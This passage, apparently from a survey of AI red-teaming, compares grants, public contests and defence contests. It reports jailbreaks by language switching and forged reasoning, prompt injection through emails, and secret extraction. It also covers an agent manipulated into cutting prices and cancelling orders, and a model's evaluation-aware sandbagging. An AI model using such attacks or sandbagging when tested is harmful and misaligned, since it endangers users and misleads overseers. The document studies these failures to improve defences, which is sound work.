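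Yong and colleagues think GPT-4's safety training, which relied mostly on English, failed to carry over to other languages the model understood well enough to answer in. Their results fit this explanation, but they could not test it because OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4 learned those languages. They acknowledge that they showed how the safeguards failed but not why. In two of the scarce-data languages, about two thirds of the replies were unclear, and the team did not investigate whether bad machine translation or GPT-4's own limitations were responsible.

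The study provides some of the evidence missing from Microsoft's argument for recruiting outside specialists. Three university researchers, supported by the networking company Cisco, found a serious gap in a product that OpenAI had already tested and released. However, they didn't need to know the languages because free or cheap translation software was enough, though a fluent speaker might have found more.

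The researchers told OpenAI before they published, but they report no reply. Other groups soon published similar findings. Nearly three years later, Timm and colleagues included translation among their techniques and found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The simplest form of the weakness may therefore be gone from OpenAI's flagship model, but the study does not give separate results for languages with little training data.

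### Strengths and limits of hypothesis-led studies

A researcher who states a hypothesis before running an experiment also commits to what would count as evidence against it. Wu's idea about convolutional networks led to a testable prediction, which turned out to be wrong. A contestant who has just beaten KataGo for a prize has little reason to spend months building a different kind of Go program to find out why the attack worked. Unless researchers register their plans publicly, though, readers have to trust that the researchers chose the hypothesis and the threshold for success before they saw the data.

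Controls help explain a failure only if researchers can change one part of the system and leave the rest alone. Tseng and colleagues could replace KataGo's network, and Dombrowski and colleagues could alter Llama's refusals and then check its knowledge. With GPT-4, outsiders could change only the input. Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results of Claude and GPT to more than a year of work on layered defences. This is plausible, but they couldn't switch off the layers one at a time to see which mattered. As a result, the studies that explain the most are of open systems, and studies of the commercial products most people use mainly compare and rank them.

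Limited money also restricts study designs. Dombrowski's team had eight high-end processors and could apply only one of its two methods of removing safeguards to the largest Llama model. Timm's team relied on a single expert, so nobody knows how much the results would change with another. Funders can add other limits. For its first round, the AI Safety Fund would pay only for research on models already in use, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (2024), so its grantees could not use the money to find flaws before the public was exposed to them.

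Developers also replace models faster than researchers can write papers. The success rates for GPT-4 are for a version from June 2023 and are now mostly of historical interest. An explanation can stay useful for longer. For example, safety training may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of input, so testers can try such inputs on any new model. To keep its results current, FAR.AI updates its leaderboard as new models come out, but this gives up some of the depth of a single study.

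All four of these studies report that safeguards or defences failed. This is probably because a team that spends six months attacking a model without success will find the paper hard to write and may never publish it. The published record is therefore a poor guide to how often safeguards fail. Comparative studies are less affected by this bias, because a failure on one model makes another model's resistance worth reporting. Without the failures of Grok and Gemini, the results for Claude and GPT might not have seemed worth publishing.

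### What the grants caused

Few funders publish enough to show what their money achieved. In 2024 the AI Safety Fund promised to publish research outcomes on its website. In August 2026 the fund's page on the Frontier Model Forum's site listed two rounds of grants and some news, but no findings. The Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that it had allocated more than $10 million (Frontier Model Forum, *The AI Security Landscape*), but that figure measures only spending. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page explains how to apply to the Challenge Fund but lists no winners, and FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page names four grantees but none of their papers.

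Acknowledgements fill only some of the gaps. *STACK* (2025), by Ian McKenzie and colleagues, covers attacks on the layers of filters around a model and acknowledges funding from the AI Security Institute. The money probably came from a part of the institute's budget other than the Challenge Fund, which the paper does not mention. The fund had opened only three months earlier and takes about two months to reach a decision. *TamperBench* (2026), a study of how well safety training survives tampering, lists many supporters, including Canadian and German public funders, a university chair, Coefficient Giving, the sponsors of a research institute and a nonprofit that lent computing. Each could count the paper among its achievements, though perhaps none was essential to it.

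Some of this research would happen without any grants. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in words also refuse to carry them out when they act as agents. All the models showed some mismatch between their words and their actions. The paper's only author paid for the work personally, used simulated tools and borrowed the attack scenarios from earlier benchmarks. Training a professional-level Go program, by contrast, took 563 days of processor time, which few people could pay for themselves. Grants probably matter most for expensive work like this.

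The Challenge Fund asks applicants to propose research that would not otherwise occur. Applicants have an incentive to say theirs qualifies, and a funder can't easily check this when it awards the grants. It could find out later by comparing the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out. The AI Safety Fund turned down about 90 proposals in its second round. If many of those teams did the research anyway, the grants added less research than they funded.

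## Public events and contests judged on written reports

Public events give hundreds or thousands of people a few hours with a model and reward those who make it fail, whereas grants give a few specialists months. At the first large event of this kind, participants could earn the reward with a single conversation in which the model failed. Later contests required a written report with enough evidence for someone else to check the failure.

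### The crowd at DEF CON 2023

In August 2023, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence held the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supplied language models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The White House's science office sponsored the event, and Alan Mislove, an official there, described it in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) as the first public assessment of its kind.

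Each contestant had 50 minutes and a list of 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Some tasks were games with a clear way to win, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or make a mistake in arithmetic. In others, which concerned harm to society, contestants tried to make models defame a public figure, invent a law, or call one group of people less valuable than another. The three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

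The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations for grading, and the graders accepted 2,702. The slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but these totals give 42.3%. Neither figure measures how often the models failed, since participants chose what to submit. Accepted conversations made up 15.5% of all conversations, but even this rate combines results from eight models and 21 tasks of very different difficulty.

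Contestants also chose which tasks to try. They held 2,350 conversations on the credit card task and only 191 on "overcorrection", in which a model treats a minority group inconsistently because it is too careful. The credit card task may have drawn more conversations because success was easy to recognise, or because people needed more tries at it.

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' analysis, which came out the same year. The analysts grouped the tasks into factuality, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity. They found that the most successful strategies looked much like ordinary use. For example, a model would often agree with a false statement from a user who sounded authoritative. The finding mattered beyond security because someone who was sincerely mistaken could have got the same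 false confirmation.

Humane Intelligence released the conversations for other researchers to study, but without labels showing which company's model had produced them. The models also differed in kind, because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others had supplied complete products with extra filters. Researchers could therefore use the data to describe the language models of 2023 as a group, but not to rank them or fix a particular one. In *Generative Red Team 3*, AI Village later concluded that the format of its own 2023 event uncovered no unknown flaws and gave no insight into how to improve the models.

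### Regional experts in Singapore

In late 2024 Humane Intelligence helped run a more focused exercise with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. They wanted to know whether language models repeat stereotypes that matter in Asia, and whether this happens in everyday use. The 54 participants, from nine countries, were experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). The participants tested four models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, under code names that hid who made them.

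The experts contributed most clearly before testing began. In two online workshops, they adapted a standard American list of biases to their own countries. The Indian group added caste and ranked it first. The Vietnamese group pointed out that age prejudice in Vietnam is usually directed at the young. An American tester with translation software could have asked a model about age in Vietnamese, but would probably have looked for the wrong prejudice. This supports Microsoft's argument about regional expertise better than the 2023 study of GPT-4 does, since the researchers in that study needed only machine translation.

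IMDA told participants to behave like ordinary users and avoid hacking techniques. They found that flattering questions were especially likely to elicit stereotypes. Models that might have refused to name the poorest city in China or the ugliest people in South Korea gave biased answers when asked about the richest city or the prettiest people. A larger online round followed in December.

| Exercise | Participants | Sent for judging | Accepted | Accepted per participant |
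|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 | 6,384 | 2,702 | 1.2 |
| Singapore, in person | 54 | 2,209 | 1,335 | 24.7 |
| Singapore, online | 308 | 3,104 | 1,887 | 6.1 |

The large differences in the last column are weak evidence of differences in skill, because the participants worked under different conditions. The Singapore experts had half a day, training and a single subject, while the DEF CON contestants had 50 minutes and 21 tasks. The online participants had 12 days and could take part whenever they liked.

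The scoring also shaped the results by rewarding short conversations. A failure in one prompt earned three points and a failure in three prompts earned one, because IMDA wanted short examples that it could turn into a benchmark. In the in-person round, 86% of the accepted failures took only one prompt. IMDA presents this as a sign that bias is easy to elicit, but the scoring partly explains it. Single prompts did often work, since experts found more than a thousand successful ones in half a day.

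IMDA's comparison between languages needs similar care. Prompts in regional languages produced 69% of the accepted failures and English prompts 31%. IMDA notes that the participants' language skills influenced this split. IMDA's staff graded the English answers, while an annotator from each country graded the rest. More lenient annotators could have widened the gap even if the models behaved the same in every language. A fairer test would ask the same questions in both languages and count every attempt, as the study of GPT-4 did.

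Singapore continued the series in 2026, when over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries looked for data leaks in applications built on language models, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, an IMDA official warns that safeguards that look robust in English can still fail when users switch to another language, script or local slang.

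### Attacking the model card at DEF CON 2024

AI Village dropped the task list for its second event, in August 2024. It asked hackers to prove that a model did not match its model card, the developer's published statement of what the model is for and how well it performs. The target was OLMo, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, screened OLMo's conversations for harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that the organisers deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious to be true.

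The new design depended on the difference between a vulnerability, which is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, and a flaw. A flaw is a repeatable departure from what the developer promises in the documentation, whether or not it is a security hole. McGregor and colleagues give the example of lawyers who filed court briefs citing cases that chatbots had made up. Nobody had attacked the chatbots, but the lawyers, their clients and the courts were all harmed. One successful jailbreak need not be a flaw, because a developer who promises that a model will refuse 95% of harmful requests has admitted that it will sometimes comply.

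Proving a flaw therefore takes statistics. One claim in the card was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. Suppose a contestant asks 20 such questions and the model answers two, a failure rate of 10%. If the true rate were 5%, the maximum under that claim, the model would still answer two or more about 26% of the time, so the result is weak evidence. If the contestant asks 100 questions and the model answers ten, the failure rate is again 10%, but the chance of a result at least this bad falls to about 3%.

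This calculation assumes that the contestant did not test questions first and submit only the ones that worked. The organisers reduced this risk by logging every prompt and answer, so contestants could not hide failed attempts. Even if a shortfall is real, it may not matter. Writing later for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, the winner of the prize for best single submission asked whether a model that refused only 90% of toxic questions about left-handed people would really need a new card.

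The 495 participants produced 200 reports. A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged them on the spot by asking whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the card. Most reports failed on importance, typically because they showed only one example of a known kind of failure. On the first day, the panel responded by adding a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic flaws. Contestants then mass-produced jailbreaks for $50 each, and by evening the panel had stopped paying for them.

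One security engineer was frustrated when the panel rejected his single prompts. He then benefited from the $50 bounties, but was frustrated again when jailbreaks no longer qualified. He kept going and earned two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He made $2,350 in all, close to a third of the $7,400 that McGregor and colleagues say the event paid out. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* puts the payout at $7,850, shared among 48 people. By either account, about nine in ten participants earned nothing.

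The panel also discovered its own mistake. WildGuard was supposed to block harmful requests, but in the version at the event it only prompted OLMo to try again and refuse. This made jailbreaks easier, an effect reflected in many of the reports, and meant that the hackers tested a weaker system than the documentation described. The mistake was a useful finding because a company that combines the two models could easily make it too.

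### The report on invented laws

The winner for best single submission had started with a jailbreak that got past WildGuard by switching between languages and earned a bounty. On the second day the organisers required reports in English because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. The rule was practical, but it excluded the type of weakness that Singapore's experts would look for three months later.

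After talking to an organiser, the contestant realised that the target was the model card, not the model. The card presented OLMo as suitable for all common uses and did not mention legal advice. The contestant first tried to get the model to agree with popular misconceptions about the law. This worked, but someone had to read every answer closely to confirm that it was wrong. The contestant then tried asking for help with laws that did not exist, such as a state bill on AI and food hygiene. Any summary of an imaginary bill must be fabricated, so a judge with no legal training could tell that the model had failed.

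The contestant wrote eight prompts of this kind and submitted them with figures for how often each one worked. The judges replied that the report was close to earning a top-tier bounty but needed 20 different prompts. With eight, the failures might have come from a quirk of wording. The contestant wrote 12 more about other imaginary documents, and the report won.

The Allen Institute then changed the card to state that the model might give professional advice by accident and was no substitute for a qualified professional. McGregor and colleagues add that the institute had already ruled out legal advice in another document, which the participants had not seen. The report therefore revealed a discrepancy between the two documents as well as a failure of the model. McGregor and colleagues expect the new wording to make mishaps like the lawyers' much less likely among responsible users, but that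 depends on people reading the card, and the model could still invent laws.

The event also cast doubt on the test results behind the card. AI Village had assumed they were reliable, but found that some of the tests were faulty. It designed its third event to pay participants for finding errors in the tests.

### OpenAI's contest on gpt-oss-20b

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models and opened a contest to find weaknesses in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. The model could run on most desktops and laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Red Teaming*. The contest took place on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and offered ten prizes of $50,000 each. Contestants had three weeks and could use any method that did not alter the model's weights, including examining its internal workings.

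Each team could submit up to five findings, along with a write-up of its methods and the files others would need to reproduce the results. According to OpenAI's *Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), judges gave each finding up to ten points each for severity, the number of people it could harm, novelty, reproducibility and the quality of the method. A finding that nobody could reproduce got zero for reproducibility, and full marks required software that demonstrated the problem automatically in several variations. Three of the seven judges worked for OpenAI, and the others included staff of Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute.

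Published participation figures conflict. A surviving copy of the contest page lists 5,555 entrants and 207 submissions, while MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from a machine-learning centre in Munich, gives over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries. Entrants are people who signed up, and many never submitted anything. The copy was probably made before the deadline, because it gives only an estimated date for announcing the winners. The final totals were most likely close to MCML's figures, presumably after a rush of submissions in the last days.

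One winning team, from the company Holistic AI and University College London, found weaknesses that appeared only when the model worked as an agent. In one test, an attack that always failed on the model alone succeeded 67% of the time when the model was handing work to a copy of itself. Holistic AI's announcement (2025) does not give the number of tries, and the company sells software for overseeing AI systems, so it benefits from the conclusion. Still, the result illustrates evaluators' warning that testing a model without its harness can miss weaknesses.

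Another project found that text from a user could pass for the model's own reasoning about its rules. The researchers examined the model's internal activity and found that it classified the forged text much as it did its own reasoning. Outsiders could not have obtained this explanation of the attack from a closed model. Durner reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the attack also worked on o4-mini, one of OpenAI's commercial models at the time.

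Nils Durner reports in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* that Durner's entry received an honourable mention for work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging". Sandbagging means performing below one's true ability, and Durner documented that the model behaved differently depending on whether it appeared to be under test. Such findings matter more than most because they affect the value of other tests. If a model is more careful whenever a prompt looks like a test, red-teamers will underestimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. The inconsistency does not prove that the model means to deceive anyone, since the wording of a prompt can change a model's answers for many reasons.

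As with Llama and Qwen, the developer cannot fix copies of gpt-oss-20b that people have already downloaded. OpenAI's newer commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did well in FAR.AI's 2026 comparison, but that study tested answers to harmful requests, so it does not show whether the weaknesses in agents remain.

### Evidence from counts and from reports

Invented laws came up at both DEF CON events. In 2023 contestants held 435 conversations in which they tried to get a model to invent or misstate a US law. Each accepted conversation showed that one of eight models had failed once, but the released data did not identify which. The 2024 report identified the model and gave a success rate for each of 20 variations, so the developer could act on it immediately. The failure was already well known by then, but the report was valuable because it connected the failure to a promise that somebody was responsible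 for keeping.

Large counts are still useful because thousands of graded answers, like Singapore's, can become a benchmark, which a single excellent report cannot. But the count depends on the instructions as well as on the model. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them to name three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the 45 versions to the same automated attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five open models.

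Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they defined the harm. They were also higher when the description of the harm was very general or very specific than when it was in between. The attacker was a language model, so people might respond differently, but it would be surprising if they ignored their instructions. Participants in Singapore received sample prompts, while hackers at DEF CON in 2024 received little guidance beyond the rubric, which is another reason not to compare the two events' totals.

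Judged reports have a different weakness, because contestants can keep adjusting an example until it works. The final version may therefore provide little evidence of how the model behaves unprovoked. *Misalignment Bounty* (2025), which describes a contest for examples of agents pursuing aims their users did not intend, acknowledges this problem. The contest's organisers checked entries more thoroughly than most. Each entry was a self-contained software environment in which they ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3. An AI judge then looked for genuine misbehaviour in the records of these runs, and people reviewed all the examples. But the organisers did not vary the prompts, so a winning example might have depended on its exact wording.

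Results are easiest to reproduce with open models. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reports identical outputs from gpt-oss-20b on repeated runs on a single desktop computer with fixed settings. A commercial model can change between the contestant's attempt and the judge's, and if the developer has updated it, nobody can check the result on the earlier version.

Careful judging is also slow. If all 600 teams in OpenAI's contest had submitted five findings, the seven judges would have had about 3,000 to assess in 16 days, or 27 each per day. They must have sorted the entries quickly, had help, or received far fewer findings than the rules allowed. When judging is rushed, a report that is hard to follow can easily lose out, even if the discovery is important. Events scored by counting lose fewer findings, because a contestant who can't write a paper can still submit a conversation.

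### The charge of security theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six exercises, including DEF CON 2023, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They warned that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk came close to security theatre, which makes people feel safer without protecting them. The exercises often had a vague purpose. Crowds with little time focused on the harms that were easiest to produce and could leave harder ones untested. Organisers followed no common standard for reporting. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether anyone had fixed the problems, and none of the six exercises led a developer to withhold a model.

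The 2023 event fits much of this description. The organisers' press release led with the number of messages, which is a measure of attendance, and rounded 164,208 up to "more than 165,000". But the event also had aims besides security. SeedAI brought 220 students to Las Vegas. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed practitioners and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, and they consider teaching people how these systems fail to be a real benefit. DEF CON 2023 may well have succeeded as a public lesson, but it becomes a problem when a government or a company cites such an event as evidence that models are safe. Feffer and colleagues did not dismiss red-teaming either, because in all six cases it had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss.

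The later exercises address the complaint about purpose fairly well. Singapore defined its harms beforehand and published its instructions to participants and annotators. DEF CON 2024 used a public document to define failure, and OpenAI published its scoring scale. Organisers also tried to get more from participants than the easy successes of a 50-minute session. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online exercise in autumn 2024 that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people to attack three systems, including a meal planner that might give dangerous advice. The organisers then drew on the 30 best performers for a three-day in-person exercise at a security conference. Kennedy and colleagues, who include several of the organisers, argue that public bodies elsewhere could copy this model, but they give no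 count of the failures found or the repairs that followed.

Jen Weedon, who used to run red-teaming at the games company Niantic, responded to the gpt-oss-20b contest two days after it opened. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025), she welcomed the contest but asked who decides which risks count. OpenAI wanted problems that nobody had reported before, so a team that carefully measured a familiar harm could expect a low score for novelty. Singapore's work on stereotypes would probably have done badly. Weedon also warned that the contest might be "sophisticated accountability theater" unless OpenAI disclosed which findings it acted on and why.

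The contest's design only partly meets this objection. Judges from rival companies and a government institute made it harder for OpenAI to favour harmless findings, and the requirement for reproducible evidence let others test the winners' claims. But the judges had no say over what OpenAI did with the findings, and the rules did not commit the company to fix anything or explain its decisions.

Timing also limited the contest. OpenAI had released gpt-oss-20b before contestants could test it, so no finding, however serious, could have delayed the release. Singh and colleagues see this as a general imbalance of power, in which the public may test finished systems but has no part in shaping those still under development. DEF CON 2024 went furthest towards correcting this imbalance, because people responsible for OLMo's safety attended and could rewrite its documentation, though changes to the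 model still had to wait for the next version.

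## Contests that test proposed defences

A contest can also test a safeguard before anyone has built it into a product. Depending on the contest, the organisers or the participants supply a defence, such as a filter that looks for hidden instructions in emails, and attackers try to defeat it.

The organisers of a defence contest can test several defences on the same model and compare the results. When someone breaks a finished product, by contrast, outsiders usually can't tell which part failed. Organisers can also tell attackers how the defences work, which a company would rarely do for its own product. This makes the test harder, but it can expose defences that depend on secrecy and may stop working once their design leaks.

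The rules of these contests have to include a check that a defended model can still do ordinary work, because a chatbot that refuses every request never reveals a secret.

### Guarding a secret at SaTML 2024

Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues ran a contest at SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security, and described it in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024). They hid a six-character secret in a chatbot's standing instructions. Teams first built defences for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, two models that are now long out of date. A defence could include extra instructions, a short program that edited the chatbot's replies, and a second language model that rewrote them. Thirty-nine teams submitted 72 defences, and 44 of these passed a check on usefulness and went on to the attack phase.

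Attackers could practise on each defence as much as they liked. In the scored round, they had ten guesses at each secret. A correct guess was worth 1,000 points if the team used only one conversation with the chatbot, and 50 fewer for each further conversation. The first three teams to break a defence earned a bonus. Every success also cut the value of that defence by 15% for all teams, so attackers gained most from defences that few others could break. The best defence was the one the fewest teams broke.

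Attackers broke each of the 44 defences at least once, although only 35 of the 65 attacking teams broke any. They extracted a secret in just 4% of the 137,063 conversations. A company that saw only this percentage might have thought its defence was working well.

The three winning defences all used decoys, which are false secrets for attackers to find. The decoys slowed attackers down, but they never changed, and the best teams learned to recognise them. Some teams used a defence's reactions to check whether they had the real secret without using up a guess. A filter can therefore leak information about what it protects. Two of the three winning defence teams also won prizes for attacking. Participants had often assumed, correctly, that their rivals would build defences like their own.

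The SaTML defenders knew exactly which six characters to protect, an advantage few companies have. A company that wants its chatbot to withhold other customers' data can't list every sentence that would reveal some of it. But a company can repair a filter or close an attacker's account during an attack, while the SaTML teams could not change their defences once the attacks began.

### Microsoft's email assistant

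*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger contest that Microsoft researchers and others ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Much as in the inbox example, a simulated user asked an assistant about recent messages, and participants wrote an email intended to make the assistant send a message the user had not requested. Participants knew how the defences worked. They never saw the assistant's reply, but after each submission the contest's website showed them which steps had succeeded.

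The organisers supplied five defences. One marked the emails so that the model could distinguish them from the user's request. Three were detectors: Microsoft's commercial text classifier, a monitor that checked the model's internal activity for signs of drift from its task, and a language model instructed to spot attacks. The fifth combined the other four. The main phase had 40 targets, one for each combination of defence, model (Phi-3 or GPT-4o-mini) and four arrangements of the inbox. Prizes depended on how hard a target was and how early a team beat it.

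In the main phase, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions. About 3,000, or fewer than 1%, got past the defence and made the assistant send exactly the right message. Another 21,400 would have worked if a detector had not caught them. Evading the detectors somewhat conflicted with controlling the model. Of the emails that detectors caught, 19% got the model to send something, compared with 4% of those they missed. A blunt instruction is presumably more likely to work on the model but also easier to detect.

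Teams often sent many variations on one idea, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also calculated, for each target, the share of teams trying it that eventually beat it. The middle column of the table gives this share for GPT-4o-mini when the attacker had to steal a figure from another email. The last column covers only the teams that succeeded, across all four inbox arrangements.

| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded | Average submissions before the first success |
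|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Marking the emails | 53% | Not reported |
| Monitor of internal activity | 44% | 159 |
| Language-model detector | 32% | 506 |
| All of them together | 17% | Not reported |

Microsoft's own classifier did worst, and its researchers had no commercial reason to publish that result. Many of the successful attack emails read like ordinary work messages, which often contain instructions too, so a filter that looks only at the wording has little basis for telling them apart.

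For the second phase, the organisers improved the detectors, gave the model defensive instructions and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. This time nobody beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. The attackers were at least as skilled as before. The original text classifier caught 43% of the second-phase emails that moved the model to act, down from 60% in the first phase. However, each target drew on average fewer than half as many submissions as in the first phase. The organisers also made all their changes at once, so nobody can tell which ones helped.

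Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the collected attacks on other models without the detectors, counting only whether the model took the unauthorised action. The attacks worked 47% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5 with extended reasoning, both from 2025. They then had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from a catalogue of the participants' methods, without letting it learn from failed attempts. Ninety of the new attacks worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 worked on GPT-5.2.

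### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Researchers more often test a defence on a fixed set of known attacks, which takes little effort and is easy to repeat. Suppose a company collects 500 hidden lines that have fooled email assistants and trains a filter until it catches every one. The perfect score shows only that the filter has learned those 500 lines. A real attacker whose line fails will write another, and may try something unlike anything in the collection.

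Attack success rates against Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama that Meta trained to resist prompt injection, have varied widely with the test. Its developers reported a rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with fixed attacks. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from the Microsoft contest against it, 32% worked, although nobody had written them to target SecAlign. Software that revised its attacks in response to SecAlign's behaviour succeeded in 96% of the scenarios it tried. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the software could make up to 800 attempts at each scenario and needed only one success.

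The 96% comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which reported adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Its 14 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences gave the model extra instructions or retrained it on known attacks. Others filtered what the model read, or ran a hidden check that attackers were not supposed to know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

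The table shows some of the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. The two attack columns give the share of scenarios in which an attack worked.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Marking untrusted text, as in Microsoft's contest | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |

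PIGuard held up best, but the model completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. The fixed attack was even more misleading for GPT-5 Mini. It never worked on that model, even without a defence, while adaptive attacks worked in 75% of scenarios. One defence, marking the text, cut that rate to 47%, though Nasr and colleagues expect that an attacker with a larger budget could bring the rate back up.

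The main objection to these results is that the attacking software got much more feedback than someone who emails a stranger's assistant would. It saw how the model responded to each attempt and, with the filters, how confident the filter was. Nasr and colleagues reply that security researchers normally assume a capable attacker who knows the design, because they want to measure the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's lack of knowledge. This seems right for a published defence, since anyone can install it and practise attacking it. Limiting the number of attempts would help less than one might expect. When Gemini was protected by marked text, half of the successful attacks needed no more than 14 attempts.

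Nasr and colleagues also left out one promising type of defence, in which an agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted material. If an inbox assistant of this type planned only to list the messages that need an answer, a line in a newsletter could not make it mark one as read as well. Most of the chosen attacks were certain to fail against such a plan. However, the assistant can't do jobs in which the next step depends on what an email says. The study is therefore strong evidence against the 12 defences but does not show that every possible defence fails.

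The study also included a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, including $8,000 for the overall winner and $200 for whoever found the shortest successful attack on each challenge. The contestants beat all 40 challenges without knowing which model they faced or whether it had a defence, though they could watch the agent work.

### Whether software can replace human attackers

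The contest and the automated attacks had 29 scenarios in common. The software succeeded in 69% of them, and the participants together succeeded in all 29. This comparison favours the participants, because up to several hundred of them might attempt a scenario that the software attacked in a single run. Only three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the software did better than the other two. In late 2025, then, good software was about as effective as a good individual but less effective than a large group.

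Nine months later, OpenAI reported a much better result for software in *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a model trained to attack other models. GPT-Red learned at the same time as a group of defending models. It earned a reward whenever it caused a genuine failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and still finishing their task. The training used about as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest runs for refining a model after its initial training.

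OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on its own copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public prize contest. The target was GPT-5.1, a model from 2025, and the scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%. The gap is hard to dismiss, but OpenAI did not state in its announcement how many people took part or how many attempts each side made. A few testers working for a few hours would be a much weaker benchmark than the 500 participants in the earlier contest.

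In FAR.AI's leaderboard study, from the same month, the human expert did better than the software. That software did not learn from the target's replies, so the result is weak evidence of how a human expert would compare with a trained attacker like GPT-Red.

GPT-Red also worked outside a benchmark, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first developed attacks in a simulation, with only partial information about the live system's design. These attacks then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel a different customer's order.

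OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The company also checked that the model had not simply become less capable or more inclined to refuse. But the figure measures the model's resistance to the attacker it was trained against. As with the Go programs, a newly trained attacker would be a better test, preferably one built by someone else. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent criminals from misusing it, so outsiders can't use it for their own tests.

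An early version of GPT-Red found what OpenAI calls a novel class of attack, based on forged reasoning. The attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. A person may have found it first, since it appears closely related to a weakness that an entrant had reported in OpenAI's 2025 contest on gpt-oss-20b.

Automated attackers also need people to check what counts as a success. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking software learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase, which was no test of the defence. The researchers checked the attacks by hand to exclude such cases. Software is probably already the better choice for trying thousands of variations when the goal is clear and a program can verify the result. There is much less evidence that it can decide which goals matter, as the regional experts did in Singapore.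 OpenAI says it will keep using human and third-party red-teamers alongside GPT-Red.

### A blinded contest to detect lies

A program can check whether an assistant sent a forbidden email, but it is harder to establish whether a model lied. A false statement may be an honest mistake, and a developer who finds one in a chat log usually has no record of what the model "knew". Schmidt Sciences funded a contest in 2026 that dealt with this by having one side produce the lies. According to the funder's *AI Interpretability* page, the contest was blinded so that the other side had to show its tools could reveal deception it did not already know about.

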